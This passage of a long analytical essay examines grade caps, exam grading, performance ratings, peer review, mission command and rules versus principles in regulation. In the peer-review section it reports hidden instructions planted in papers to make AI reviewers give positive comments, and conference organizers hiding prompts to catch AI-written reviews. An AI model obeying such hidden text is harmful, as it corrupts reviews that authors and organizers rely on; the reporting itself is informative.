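and students with the same grade share the average of their places. Suppose a seminar of ten awards six A's and four A-minuses. The four students with A-minuses share place 2.5, so their percentile rank is 17. In a lecture course of 100 with 20 A's and 80 A-minuses, the students with A-minuses get a rank of 40. The cap makes small classes attractive to students who want an A, and the ranking makes them risky for students who might miss one. The subcommittee meant the two rules to offset each other in this way.

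Instructors can avoid the cap only by giving up letter grades and marking students satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The subcommittee considered letting them keep uncapped letter grades that would not count toward honors. It decided against this because many students would have chosen uncapped courses to protect their averages, and other instructors would have felt pressure to offer more of them.

Nearly three-quarters of the seniors who answered a Harvard Crimson survey oppose the cap on A's, according to The Indian Express' *Harvard University has an A-grade problem*. The Crimson's editorial board argues in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that courses can be held to the same standard without having the same distribution of grades. Only very well-prepared students enter Mathematics 55, a famously hard course, so a fixed share of A's there may deny the top grade to work that would earn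 one elsewhere. The subcommittee suggested letting a harder and an easier version of a course share one allowance of A's, but this helps only where both versions exist.

### From impressions to checklists

The college asked instructors to observe the cap voluntarily in fall 2026, and some changed how they judge. The year before, 91 percent of undergraduates in theatre, dance and media courses received a flat A, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). David Levine, who teaches in the department, called its grading "vibes-based" and added detailed point systems to one of his courses. Peter Simpson, who teaches movement-based acting, introduced a weekly writing assignment, began grading attendance and punctuality, and gave these "mechanical" markers more weight.

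Simpson doesn't yet know how he will grade a student who performs brilliantly but does badly on the measurable tasks. He also worries that students will try to satisfy each item on the rubric instead of taking creative risks. A limit meant to make expert judgment strict again has pushed some experts toward proxies, because a point lost for lateness is easier to defend to a disappointed student than an artistic opinion. These are a few instructors' accounts from one semester, and nobody has measured the effect on students' acting.

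In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) describes a more careful design for a philosophy course on happiness. Written exams with a fixed standard decide whether a student's grade falls in the A range, the B range or lower. Very difficult multiple-choice exams then decide the grade within that range, such as an A or an A-minus. Students can help one another prepare for the written exams without hurting their own grades, and everyone who masters the material can get at least an A-minus. Students compete only on the multiple-choice exams, but this means that the format that is easiest to score decides who in the A range gets an A.

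### Princeton's limit and its repeal

Princeton adopted a limit on A-range grades, which include A-minuses, in April 2004. According to Eisgruber (2013), in *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment*, the policy recommended that each department, over time, give no more than 35 percent of its course grades in that range. The limit for independent work, such as a senior thesis, was 55 percent. The policy was looser than the cap on each course that Claybaugh describes.

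When the faculty adopted the policy, Princeton's *Faculty approves proposals to establish grading standard* listed the university among four institutions at 47 to 48 percent, apparently for A-range grades. Princeton announced that the share was 40.9 percent in 2004–05, the first year of the policy. But a committee that reviewed the policy a decade later found that grades had begun to fall a year before it started, mainly because faculty had become more aware of grade inflation, so the policy can't explain the whole drop.

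The faculty removed the numerical targets in October 2014. The committee's reasons, given in Princeton (2014), were that people misread the targets as quotas and that students felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's. The committee found no measurable harm to students' chances of jobs or graduate places. In WHYY's *Princeton nixes suggested limit on ‘A’ grades*, its chairman, the engineering professor Clarence Rowley, said students had described classmates who deliberately did not help one another. No course had a 35 percent cap, so much of this damage came from students' mistaken belief that one existed.

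Departments have set their own standards since then. According to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*, the A range had reached 66.7 percent of course grades that year. Rowley told Cipriano that his committee may have been "overly optimistic" about leaving the matter to departments. Others defend the higher grades. Smita Brunnermeier, who directs undergraduate studies in economics, believes students now have better resources and hand in better work. Nobody has tested that by regrading a mix of old and new papers with the dates removed, which would be a simple way to find out how much standards have changed.

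Adding a second judge has not kept thesis grades spread out at Princeton. More than one professor usually assesses each thesis, yet in 2025 seventeen departments gave none a grade below B. Two professors in the same department face the same students and customs, so the second is lenient for the same reasons as the first and does not correct the error.

### England's canceled exams

England offers a cleaner comparison, because an outside body normally sets and marks its school-leaving exams. Those exams were canceled in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and teachers' assessments replaced them. The table gives the official share of A-level entries in England that received an A or A*, the top two grades.

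| Year | How pupils were graded | A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Teachers' estimates, or a statistical model's grade if higher | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessments | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with deliberately generous grade boundaries | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, close to the 2019 standard | 26.5% |

It is hard to believe that pupils who had missed months of school improved this much and that the next cohorts lost nearly all of the gain. Most of the rise must have come from the change in who awarded the grades. Ofqual, the exams regulator, chose the generous boundaries in 2022, so that year's figure is weak evidence about pupils or teachers.

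The rise could have happened even if every teacher was honest. Suppose ten pupils each have a 60 percent chance of an A in an exam. A teacher who considers them one at a time may reasonably predict an A for all ten, but only about six would get one in the exam, because some pupils have a bad day. Teachers who give each pupil the benefit of the doubt will therefore inflate the total number of A's.

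Ofqual expected lenient grades from teachers in 2020, so it asked schools to rank their pupils as well as grade them, then set the grades with a statistical model based largely on each school's past results. The model lowered about 39 percent of teachers' proposed A-level grades. A strong pupil could lose a university place because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly. The model also relied more on teachers' grades where few pupils took a subject, which favored private schools with small classes. After days of protest, the government let pupils keep their teachers' grades. The episode shows how hard it is to correct lenient judgment after people have seen the original marks.

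### Ratings at work

Company supervisors face similar pressure, though not from enrollment figures. Their ratings also tend to drift upward and bunch together, as American teachers' ratings did. Two studies of company records examine when this happens.

Moers (2005), in *Discretion and Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that ratings were more lenient and more alike when supervisors used subjective measures, and also when they used several objective ones. The second finding complicates the case for using many indicators to prevent gaming, because a supervisor with several measures can emphasize whichever makes the employee look best. The study covered a single firm and did not assign the measures at random, so harder jobs may have led to both more measures and more lenient ratings.

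Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found that managers were more likely to bunch ratings near the middle and to rate leniently when they had to work harder to gather information and when they had closer relationships with their employees. Employees whose ratings were bunched near the middle improved less afterward, while those with lenient ratings did somewhat better, perhaps because they felt fairly treated. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a firm should worry less about a high average rating than about ratings that fail to separate good work from bad.

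The US Army has tried to force that separation. Because one lukewarm evaluation report can end an officer's career, commanders gave so many top ratings that promotion boards struggled to use them. A new form introduced in 1997 limited each senior rater to placing fewer than half of the officers they rated at a given rank in the top category, and the Army records any top ratings over the limit as the middle category. A 2014 revision kept a limit just under half.

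The limit itself lowers the share of top ratings, so the drop does not show that commanders became more candid. A commander who rates four captains can give the top rating to only one, even if all four are excellent. The limit also gives the commander a reason to save that rating for the captain who will soon face a promotion board, and to signal the others' merits through the wording of their comments. Readers then have to learn to treat ordinary praise as a warning.

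### When the number of winners is fixed

Scientific conferences accept only a limited share of papers, so lenient reviewers can't inflate the acceptance rate, but reviewers may still disagree about which papers to accept. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that both committees judged, they disagreed on 43, or 26 percent. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

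If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 37.5 percent. They disagreed on fewer, so their judgment was better than chance. But each committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analyzed the 2021 experiment and concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. In a later study of the 2014 reviews, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) found that reviewers identified weak papers fairly well but that their scores for accepted papers did not predict citations.

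These experiments matter for grade caps, under which professors must distinguish among strong students. Professors see much more of a student's work than a reviewer sees of a scientist's, so their judgments should be more reliable. Harvard could check this by having a second instructor grade a sample of courses without seeing the original grades.

AI has made reviewing easier, which gives reviewers another way to be lenient with themselves. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection software, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21 percent of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. The company benefits from a high estimate, and such detectors make errors. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 15.8 percent of reviews for the 2024 conference had some AI assistance. Those reviews tended to give higher scores,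 and a paper near the acceptance threshold was 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if it received one.

Some scientists have tried to exploit this. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers containing instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments, in white or tiny print that a human reader would miss. One researcher defended the text as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work. The organizers of ICML 2026 set such a trap by hiding instructions in the files they sent to reviewers, so that a review written by AI would contain telltale phrases. They then rejected about 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. This method catches only careless reviewers, since anyone who knows about the hidden text can remove it or rewrite the review.

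AI can also help human reviewers. At ICLR 2025, organizers randomly chose reviews to receive automated comments about vague or unprofessional passages, and 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The reviewers still judged the papers themselves. If many reviewers instead let the same few models judge for them, an instruction hidden in a paper or a bias in the models could sway several supposedly independent reviews of that paper.

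### What each remedy distorts

Claybaugh lists what other universities have tried.

| Remedy | University | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circulating data about grades | Yale | Grades stayed high |
| Printing each course's median grade on transcripts | Cornell, Dartmouth | Only the most dedicated students chose harder courses |
| Limiting A's | Princeton, Wellesley | Faculty lifted the limits within ten years |

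Of the three, only caps force a change in grades, and they work for as long as the faculty keeps them. They disadvantage strong groups, which get no more top marks than weak ones. They also shift leniency to the next grade down. Under Harvard's rule, an instructor can still give an A-minus to every student who misses an A, so employers will learn more about the top third of students and perhaps nothing new about the rest.

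Percentile ranks discourage that, because a student in a bunched group ranks lower than one who is clearly ahead of classmates. But ranks turn classmates into rivals. Overtaking one classmate is worth about 1 percentile point in a class of 100 but 11 in a seminar of ten, and seminars depend most on students helping one another. Harvard (2026) noted that few students believe they would sabotage a classmate for an A. The more likely harm is the one Rowley described, in which students stop sharing notes.

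Outside examiners relieve teachers of the pressure to mark leniently, provided the examiners are independent. British universities appoint external examiners from other universities to review samples of marked work, but the share of English graduates with first-class degrees still rose from about one in six to more than one in three in the decade to 2020–21. Those examiners work at universities with the same incentives, and they comment on marks without setting them. England's school exams held their standard much better, but an exam board can't assess an acting class, and teachers concentrate on what the exam will cover.

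New South Wales, an Australian state, combines teacher assessment with a statewide exam for its school-leaving certificate. Teachers assess pupils throughout the final year, and the state then adjusts each school group's marks to match the group's exam results. In a simplified example, a teacher gives three pupils 70, 80 and 90, and their exam marks average 65, so the state lowers the school marks to 55, 65 and 75. If the teacher had given 80, 90 and 100, the adjusted marks would be the same, so the teacher gains nothing by being lenient to the whole class. The adjustment keeps the teacher's ranking, so it does not correct favoritism within the class. It also ties coursework marks to exam results, so a class whose teacher skipped part of the exam syllabus loses marks even on good coursework.

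## Whether commanding by intent works better than managing by metrics

Grade caps and exam adjustments tighten control over people whose judgment has drifted, but many armies argue for looser control in battle. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to them. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) argues that no one at headquarters knows enough or can decide fast enough to direct a battle in detail, and that the officers on the spot often see more.

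### What the commander's intent contains

The commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for and what success would look like. In American doctrine it may have three parts: the purpose, the key tasks the force as a whole must perform, and the end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation is over. The manual advises commanders to write it themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. A British field manual quoted by the military website Wavell Room (2021) defines intent more simply, as a statement of the outcome the commander wants.

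The difference from detailed command is easiest to see in an order. Suppose a battalion commander needs a company to take a bridge. A detailed order might read:

> Company B will leave at 0100 and follow the east road to the mill bridge, with 1st Platoon leading. 1st Platoon will cross and dig in on the far bank. 2nd Platoon will hold the near bank and 3rd Platoon will clear the mill. Report at each checkpoint and wait for permission to cross.

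The same order in the style of mission command might read:

> The brigade must get its tanks over the river by dawn to cut off the enemy's retreat. Company B will secure a crossing that can carry tanks and keep it open until 0700. By then no enemy should be able to fire on the crossing from close range. Stay west of the railway, because our artillery will be firing east of it.

If the enemy blows up the bridge at 0200, the first captain's order no longer makes sense and the captain must ask for a new one, while the second captain can look for a ford. The second order still contains one strict rule, about the railway, because a mistake there would bring the company under fire from its own side.

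Under a third kind of order, managing by metrics, the brigade would rate companies on the number of bridges they captured. The captain would also choose the method here, but a number would replace the purpose, and a company could score well by seizing undefended footbridges that no tank can use.

### The conditions for giving freedom

American doctrine requires subordinates to depart from an order that no longer fits the situation if doing so serves the commander's intent and is worth the risk of disrupting other units. If they have time, they should ask first. Commanders stay responsible for the result and continue to supervise. They keep tighter control over operations that need exact timing, such as landing troops by helicopter, than over the pursuit of a retreating enemy.

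How much freedom a commander can safely give depends on the people involved. They need the competence to choose a good method, which takes training. They need to trust one another, because a lieutenant who expects punishment for an honest mistake will wait for instructions. They also need a shared understanding of the situation and of how their army fights, so that units that have just met can predict each other's actions. The Centre for Army Leadership (2024), a British Army body, gives a similar list: timely decisions, unity of command, freedom of action, trust, mutual understanding, and a responsibility to act on the superior's intent.

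Commanding by intent grew out of the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought commanders could not rely on any plan after first meeting the enemy's main force. He wanted them to issue only essential orders, and an 1888 German regulation adopted his approach, known as *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission tactics").

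Armies usually defend mission command with stories of success. In the U.S. Army's account of the invasion of Sicily in 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their targets. Small groups attacked whatever enemy they found, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. But armies have less reason to publicize officers who misread their commander's intent and lost their companies, so such stories can't show how often mission command works.

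### Counting bodies and scoring hamlets in Vietnam

The best-known case of judging a war by numbers is the American war in Vietnam. Captured territory was a poor measure of progress against guerrillas who lived among villagers. The American command hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so it counted bodies.

The Army tracked far more than the body count, though popular accounts treat it as the only measure of progress, as Daddis (2011) shows in *No Sure Victory*, a history by an Army officer. According to War on the Rocks, a defense website that draws on Daddis, General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces, knew the count's limits and used other measures too. The worst inaccuracies arose in field units, which relied on the count most and had the strongest incentives to inflate it. In Operation Speedy Express (1968–69), for example, the 9th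 Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons, or about one for every 15 bodies. Guerrillas sometimes carried off the weapons of their dead, but a gap that large suggests that many of the reported dead were civilians or were made up.

American advisers also scored the security and development of villages under the Hamlet Evaluation System. According to History News Network, these reports alone averaged 90,000 pages a month. More than 250 district advisers rated about 12,000 hamlets, or nearly 50 each per month, and most lacked the language skills and cultural knowledge to judge what villagers thought. Because a hamlet's scores all depended on the same adviser, extra questions could not correct what he had misunderstood.

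The case is evidence against relying on many indicators as well as on one. It is weaker evidence for command by intent, because the Army lacked a clear strategy connecting the fighting to a political goal, and a commander who can't say what victory would look like can't write a useful statement of intent either.

### False returns in an army that professes trust

Wong and Gerras, who both taught at the Army War College, describe a similar problem in the peacetime U.S. Army in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), a study based on discussions with officers. The Army passes requirements down to units whether or not the units can meet them all, and officers must vouch for their units' compliance. Wong had found in 2002 that a company had 297 days of mandatory training a year and only 256 days available for it.

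A captain who used all 256 days could finish 86 percent of the training. Reporting that figure would make his company look worse than those whose captains reported 100 percent. If all the captains report 100 percent, headquarters sees no sign of overload and may add another requirement. This can happen even if everyone who lies does so only to escape an impossible demand.

Wong and Gerras conclude that many officers have become "ethically numb" and that the Army itself encourages much of the dishonesty. They heard of many of the same problems in combat zones as in paperwork at home. Their method can't establish how common false reports are, because officers who agree to discuss the subject may be unusually troubled by it. But when a requirement is impossible to meet, some officers will have to either report falsely or admit failure.

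This matters for mission command because, under the doctrine, commanders are supposed to judge how far they can trust each subordinate. When an officer signs false training reports, his superior learns nothing from them about the officer's competence, and his lieutenants learn that a signature means little. Raters in the same army also inflated officer evaluation reports until the army limited top ratings. Under its doctrine, commanders are also supposed to practice mission command in garrison, since officers who have spent years filling in checklists are unlikely to show initiative when a war starts.

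### Aid projects and civil servants

Researchers can't randomly assign command styles in a war, but they have compared them in civil organizations. Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) examined more than 14,000 projects by nine international aid agencies, and compared eight projects in matched pairs. Some agencies let field staff adjust projects, while others held staff to targets from headquarters. Each agency rated its own projects, and a simple comparison of ratings would be unfair to strict raters, so Honig compared how much each agency's ratings fell in less predictable countries. Ratings fell less at agencies that gave field staff more freedom.

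The advantage of giving staff more freedom depended on the task. Staff trying to improve how a ministry works need local knowledge, and headquarters can't easily measure their progress. Tight control did comparatively well with work that headquarters can check, such as building a road. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this. But agencies differ in many other ways, including how they recruit, so the study can't fully separate the effect of freedom from those differences.

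Rasul and Rogger (2013) surveyed management in 63 organizations of Nigeria's federal civil service and built one index of officials' autonomy and another of managers' reliance on incentives and monitoring. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* compares these indexes with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects, 38 percent of which had never started. Officials could not improve these assessments by filling in a form. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy was associated with an 18 percent higher completion rate, while the same increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with a 14 percent lower rate.

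Rasul and Rogger suggest that badly aimed incentives drew officials away from other parts of their jobs. They also suspect that the incentives relied partly on subjective evaluation, which left room for harmful responses, so the result does not entirely favor judgment over measurement. Ministries may also have tightened monitoring because their projects were already failing. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, a follow-up by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, found the same pattern in 3,600 projects in Ghana, but it used the government's own progress reports and is also correlational.

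### Freeing buyers in Punjab

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, where procurement officers buy ordinary supplies for government offices and separate monitors must approve the purchases. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) worked with the provincial government and 600 officers in 26 districts. They gave some officers more authority over purchases and offered others bonuses for performance. A third group received both and a fourth received neither.

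Giving officers more autonomy but no bonuses cut prices by 9 percent without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses alone did little on average, but they lowered prices where the monitor did not delay approvals. According to time records, officers with more autonomy spent longer on procurement, though this lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays.

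A 2019 draft by Bandiera and colleagues explains the pattern with a model in which monitors have aims of their own. Suppose a supplier charges 500 rupees for a box of paper, plus 60 if he expects to wait months for payment, and an unsupervised officer would take a 20-rupee kickback. The office pays 520 without a monitor and 560 with one who prevents the kickback but is slow to approve purchases. If the monitor approves purchases within a week, the office pays 500, and supervision is worth keeping. Whether to trust the officer therefore depends on how well the monitor does the job.

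In the Indonesian road experiment, more government audits reduced theft, which seems to conflict with this result. But those auditors examined finished projects without holding up the work, whereas Punjab's monitors had to give approval first. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the Punjab study, recommends giving officers more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterward.

The experiment tests only part of mission command. It loosened control over people who already knew what to buy, and paper and other standard goods are easy to compare on price. An officer deciding how to calm a hostile town has a much vaguer task, and no one can judge the result by comparing prices.

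### When intent fails

Command by intent can fail if people disagree about the aim without noticing. Two captains may accept the same order to protect a town, but one starts foot patrols and the other raids houses at night. Doctrine tells commanders to explain their intent in person where possible, so that subordinates can ask questions. A written reply can also help. When the Union general Ulysses Grant gave William Sherman his task for the 1864 campaign, he left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied with a plan that restated the purpose, which was to break up the Confederate army facing him and keep it too busy to send troops elsewhere.

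This check catches misunderstanding, but a subordinate who privately has other aims can still restate the purpose perfectly. Commanders can also interpret the written doctrine on mission command differently. According to doc.surf's wiki page *Mission command*, a 2025 study of senior NATO officers found that they did, and that exercises tended to reward compliance over risk-taking.

Poor selection is another danger. Suppose good officers get 15 percent more done when they are free to choose their methods, and weak ones get 20 percent less done. Freedom then raises average output only if more than 57 percent of officers are good. A commander who knows which officers are good can give freedom only to them, but learning this takes time together. The Australian Army Research Centre says that trust requires education, training and shared experience. An organization that moves people every few months,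 or fills posts through patronage, may never build it.

Giving subordinates more freedom also makes abuse harder to spot. A superior can notice when someone breaks a detailed order, but people can explain almost any conduct as serving a broad purpose. For example, someone who buys from a cousin's firm can say the purchase was urgent. Commanders therefore need a way to check afterward, which is easier for purchases than for advice or diplomacy.

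### What would settle the question

Armies could test command by intent fairly without a war, at the training centers where units already fight practice battles against a resident opposing force. An army could randomly give battalions either detailed orders or orders by intent for the same mission, and in half of the battles the umpires would destroy a bridge or cut communications. Outside observers who did not know which orders a unit had received would score the outcome. The main argument for orders by intent is that they work better when something unexpected happens, so if they did no better in the disrupted battles, that argument would be wrong. The test should also record how long each unit's officers had served together, since the doctrine predicts that new teams will gain less.

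Aid agencies could run a longer trial that randomly assigns country offices to numerical targets, to a stated purpose with freedom over methods, or to a purpose with audits afterward. Outsiders would measure the results years later, using data that did not affect anyone's pay. The trial would have to last long enough for staff to learn how to exploit their freedom, because a short one might measure only their relief at losing the paperwork.

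## Whether principles resist gaming better than rules

A military commander who states a purpose and leaves the method open can usually assume that subordinates want to win. Regulators also choose between broad aims and detailed instructions, but the firms they supervise often gain by defeating the aim. Supporters of broad principles think such principles are harder to game than detailed rules.

### When the law gets its content

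Lawyers usually contrast rules with standards, and "principle", the word many regulators prefer, means much the same as "standard". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law's requirements are settled. Lawmakers settle a rule before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterward what the law required.

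A rule costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to study the question in advance. It costs less to use, because under a standard each firm has to work out what the law requires and each court has to decide the matter again. Suppose a safety rule costs $1,000,000 to write and a standard $100,000, and each later decision costs $50 under the rule and $500 under the standard. The rule is cheaper overall if it will govern more than 2,000 decisions. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

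Clarity also helps people who want to defeat the law's purpose, because they know exactly where the limits are. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, gives the example of a rule that brokers must carry out all orders for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A broker who wants more time can combine several small orders into one large enough to fall outside the rule. Regulators can add definitions and exceptions, but a longer rule has more gaps, and beyond some point it becomes less certain.

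### Stopping just short of the line

For decades American companies could lease an aircraft without showing any debt for it, provided the contract counted as a rental rather than a purchase on credit. Under a 1976 accounting standard, a lease counted as a purchase if it met any one of four tests. One test was whether the present value of the required payments (their worth today after allowing for interest) was at least 90 percent of the asset's value.

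Suppose an airline leases a $100 million aircraft for 15 years at 8 percent interest, and the lease counts as a rental under the other three tests.

| Contract | Fixed payment each year | Present value | Debt on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | $10.6 million | $90.7 million | $90.7 million |
| Redrafted | $10.4 million | $89.0 million | None |

The test left out payments that depended on use, so the leasing company can recover the missing $200,000 a year by charging for hours flown. The airline expects to pay the same total for the same aircraft, but the debt no longer appears on its balance sheet.

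Under the international standard of the period, the test was instead whether a lease passed on substantially all the risks and rewards of owning the asset, so an auditor could treat both drafts alike. But the standard also contained specific indicators, and Wynder, Baxter and Laing (2012) note that standard-setters added many of these to catch leases that companies had designed to avoid the balance sheet. From 2019, new American and international standards put most leases longer than a year on the balance sheet, so companies can no longer hide debt by staying under the 90 percent line.

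### Experiments and company accounts

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, had financial officers decide how to report a hypothetical lease under a more precise or a less precise standard. Those given the more precise standard reported more aggressively. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), an article by the consulting firm Brattle, puts the sample at nearly 100 American executives and suggests that fear of lawsuits may have made them careful. Without a numerical threshold to cite, an executive may find an aggressive choice harder to defend in court.

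*Effects of the Type of Accounting Standards and Motivation* reports a similar result from 96 accounting students. Those with a motive to make the accounts look good were more likely to report aggressively under rules than under principles.

Evidence from real accounts is divided. Collins (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, matched large companies using American standards with similar ones using international standards in 2007–2009, and the results agreed with the experiment. However, companies that use different standards also tend to face different courts and regulators. *The standard-setters' toolkit* followed retailers and transport companies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States over a period when Australia and Britain changed their standards. Neither requiring companies to apply a principle nor leaving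 out the bright lines materially increased the share of leases they reported as purchases.

Because the second study examined actual changes in standards, it gives reason to doubt that the experimental result carries over to practice. Auditors trained on the 90 percent test may have kept using it to decide what "substantially all" meant.

### How penalties change the comparison

As with inspections, how well a standard deters gaming depends on the expected penalty. Suppose a company wants to keep a lease off its balance sheet. Under a rule with a 90 percent cutoff, a lease at 89 percent carries no risk. Under a standard, the chance that a regulator will reject the company's accounting rises gradually as the lease more closely resembles a purchase.

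| Payments as a share of the asset's value | Chance of rejection | Expected penalty if the fine is $2 million | If it is $4 million | If it is $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | $1.2 million | $2.4 million | $12 million |
| 89% | 40% | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $8 million |
| 80% | 20% | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | $4 million |
| 60% | 6% | $0.12 million | $0.24 million | $1.2 million |

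The company reports the debt when the expected penalty exceeds $1 million. With a fine of $4 million, it reports the lease at 89 percent, which the bright-line rule would not require, but with a fine of $2 million it does not. With a fine of $20 million, it reports even the lease at 60 percent, which is probably a genuine rental. Black observes this last effect in finance, where firms that don't know what enforcers will accept may behave very conservatively.

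Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, use a formal model to compare the two. They find that principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce, and that the case for principles is weaker when penalties are low.

### Thirty-one standards against a thousand

In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including that staff respect residents' dignity and that residents live in a homelike environment. Most American inspectors were checking compliance with more than a thousand federal and state regulations. John and Valerie Braithwaite, two Australian social scientists, at first doubted that anyone could apply the Australian standards consistently.

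*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) reports a test in which an experienced nurse rated 50 Australian nursing homes at the same time as the government team, but independently. On a three-point scale for homelike environment, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88 percent of the homes. Their total scores for the homes had a correlation of 0.93. Earlier American studies had compared the violations that two teams cited in the same homes.

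| American study | Timing of the two inspections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8 percent of all the violations |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | One day apart | The second team cited 25 percent of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Same time | Both teams cited 58 percent of all the violations |

The measures of agreement differ, which exaggerates the contrast. Suppose two teams check the same 500 regulations and each cites 20 violations, five of them in common. The teams share 14 percent of the violations that either cited, but they agree on 94 percent of the regulations. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that the Australian raters agreed on bad ratings as often as on good ones, and that fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 standards. They also admit that their claim could be wrong,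 because all the studies were small and flawed.

Their explanation comes from watching 103 inspections in the two countries. American inspectors could not keep a thousand regulations in mind, so they formed an impression that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. Depending on how hard they searched, they might find one, three or none. A longer list therefore gave them more discretion. Australian teams discussed the evidence on every standard and had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

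The detailed system was also easier to game. One American administrator explained the appeal of fixed procedures by saying, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Where inspectors counted the residents who took part in activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count. Homes kept careful records of food temperatures, while Australian inspectors asked residents whether they liked the food.

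Two inspectors can agree because both miss the same thing. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10 percent or more, which Australian inspectors consistently missed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that the Australian system reliably found the problems that a shallow look can expose, but they recommend that its inspectors also watch treatments being given, as the Americans did.

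About 93 percent of Australian directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. When 410 directors rated their own homes, they matched the inspectors on 92 percent of ratings on average. The training probably contributed as much to this agreement as the wording of the standards did.

### Enron

Critics of rules often cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. American accounting rules allowed a company to leave a partnership's debts off its balance sheet if independent outsiders controlled the partnership and provided equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets. A partnership with $100 million of assets could therefore have $97 million of debt that did not appear on the company's balance sheet. Enron set up many such entities, and some formally met the test while Enron kept much of the risk.

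Enron also broke the rule, and the rule's clarity made this easier to prove. In a partnership called Chewco, part of the outsiders' 3 percent was borrowed money backed by cash from Enron's side. In November 2001 Enron admitted that Chewco had failed the test and corrected its accounts back to 1997.

Principles might not have prevented Enron's collapse either. Black cites the legal scholar David Kershaw's finding that the comparable British provisions contained almost the same principles and rules as the US provisions Enron faced. In her view, the main difference between the two countries was how people applied them.

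### The Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks and insurers until 2013, had 11 broad principles, including a duty to treat customers fairly. In 2007 it set out plans to rely more on them. In a speech titled *More principles, more challenges*, Kenmir, one of the FSA's managing directors, called a 9,000-page rule book unsustainable but conceded that the 11 principles alone would not be enough.

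A case against the American bank Citigroup shows why a regulator might want principles. Traders in its London office wrote a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No specific rule prohibited this, because no rule-maker had anticipated it. The FSA fined the bank £4 million under two principles, on diligence and risk management, and made it give up £9.96 million in profits.

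In September 2007 customers rushed to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank. A parliamentary committee concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to ensure that the bank would not threaten the wider system. But Northern Rock had met its detailed capital requirements, and the committee mainly criticized how the FSA ran its risk-based supervision, the system it used to decide where to spend inspectors' time. The episode still shows that a supervisor who relies on firms' own judgment has to question it, and the FSA did too little of this.

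The FSA defended principles-based regulation for a while, then renamed its approach "outcomes based" regulation. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, notes that the regulator kept the same 11 principles. Its chief executive now wanted supervisors to be braver and more intrusive.

Black also explains how principles turn into rules in practice. Officials settle on a fixed interpretation because it saves them from thinking through each case. On London's junior stock market, for example, no written rule set the share of a company that had to be open to public investors, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10 percent. Firms ask for guidance to avoid guessing wrong, and regulators answer with speeches and documents that compliance staff study for hints. If the regulator punishes every small mistake, firms demand exact boundaries, and the principles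 become a detailed code. Black's ultimate paradox is that principles can help build trust between regulators and firms but need some trust to work.

### Anti-avoidance rules and the Consumer Duty

Tax law uses detailed rules, and advisers earn fees by finding deals that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. Many countries have therefore added a general anti-avoidance rule, which despite its name is a broad standard. It lets the authorities cancel a tax saving that follows the letter of the law but abuses its purpose.

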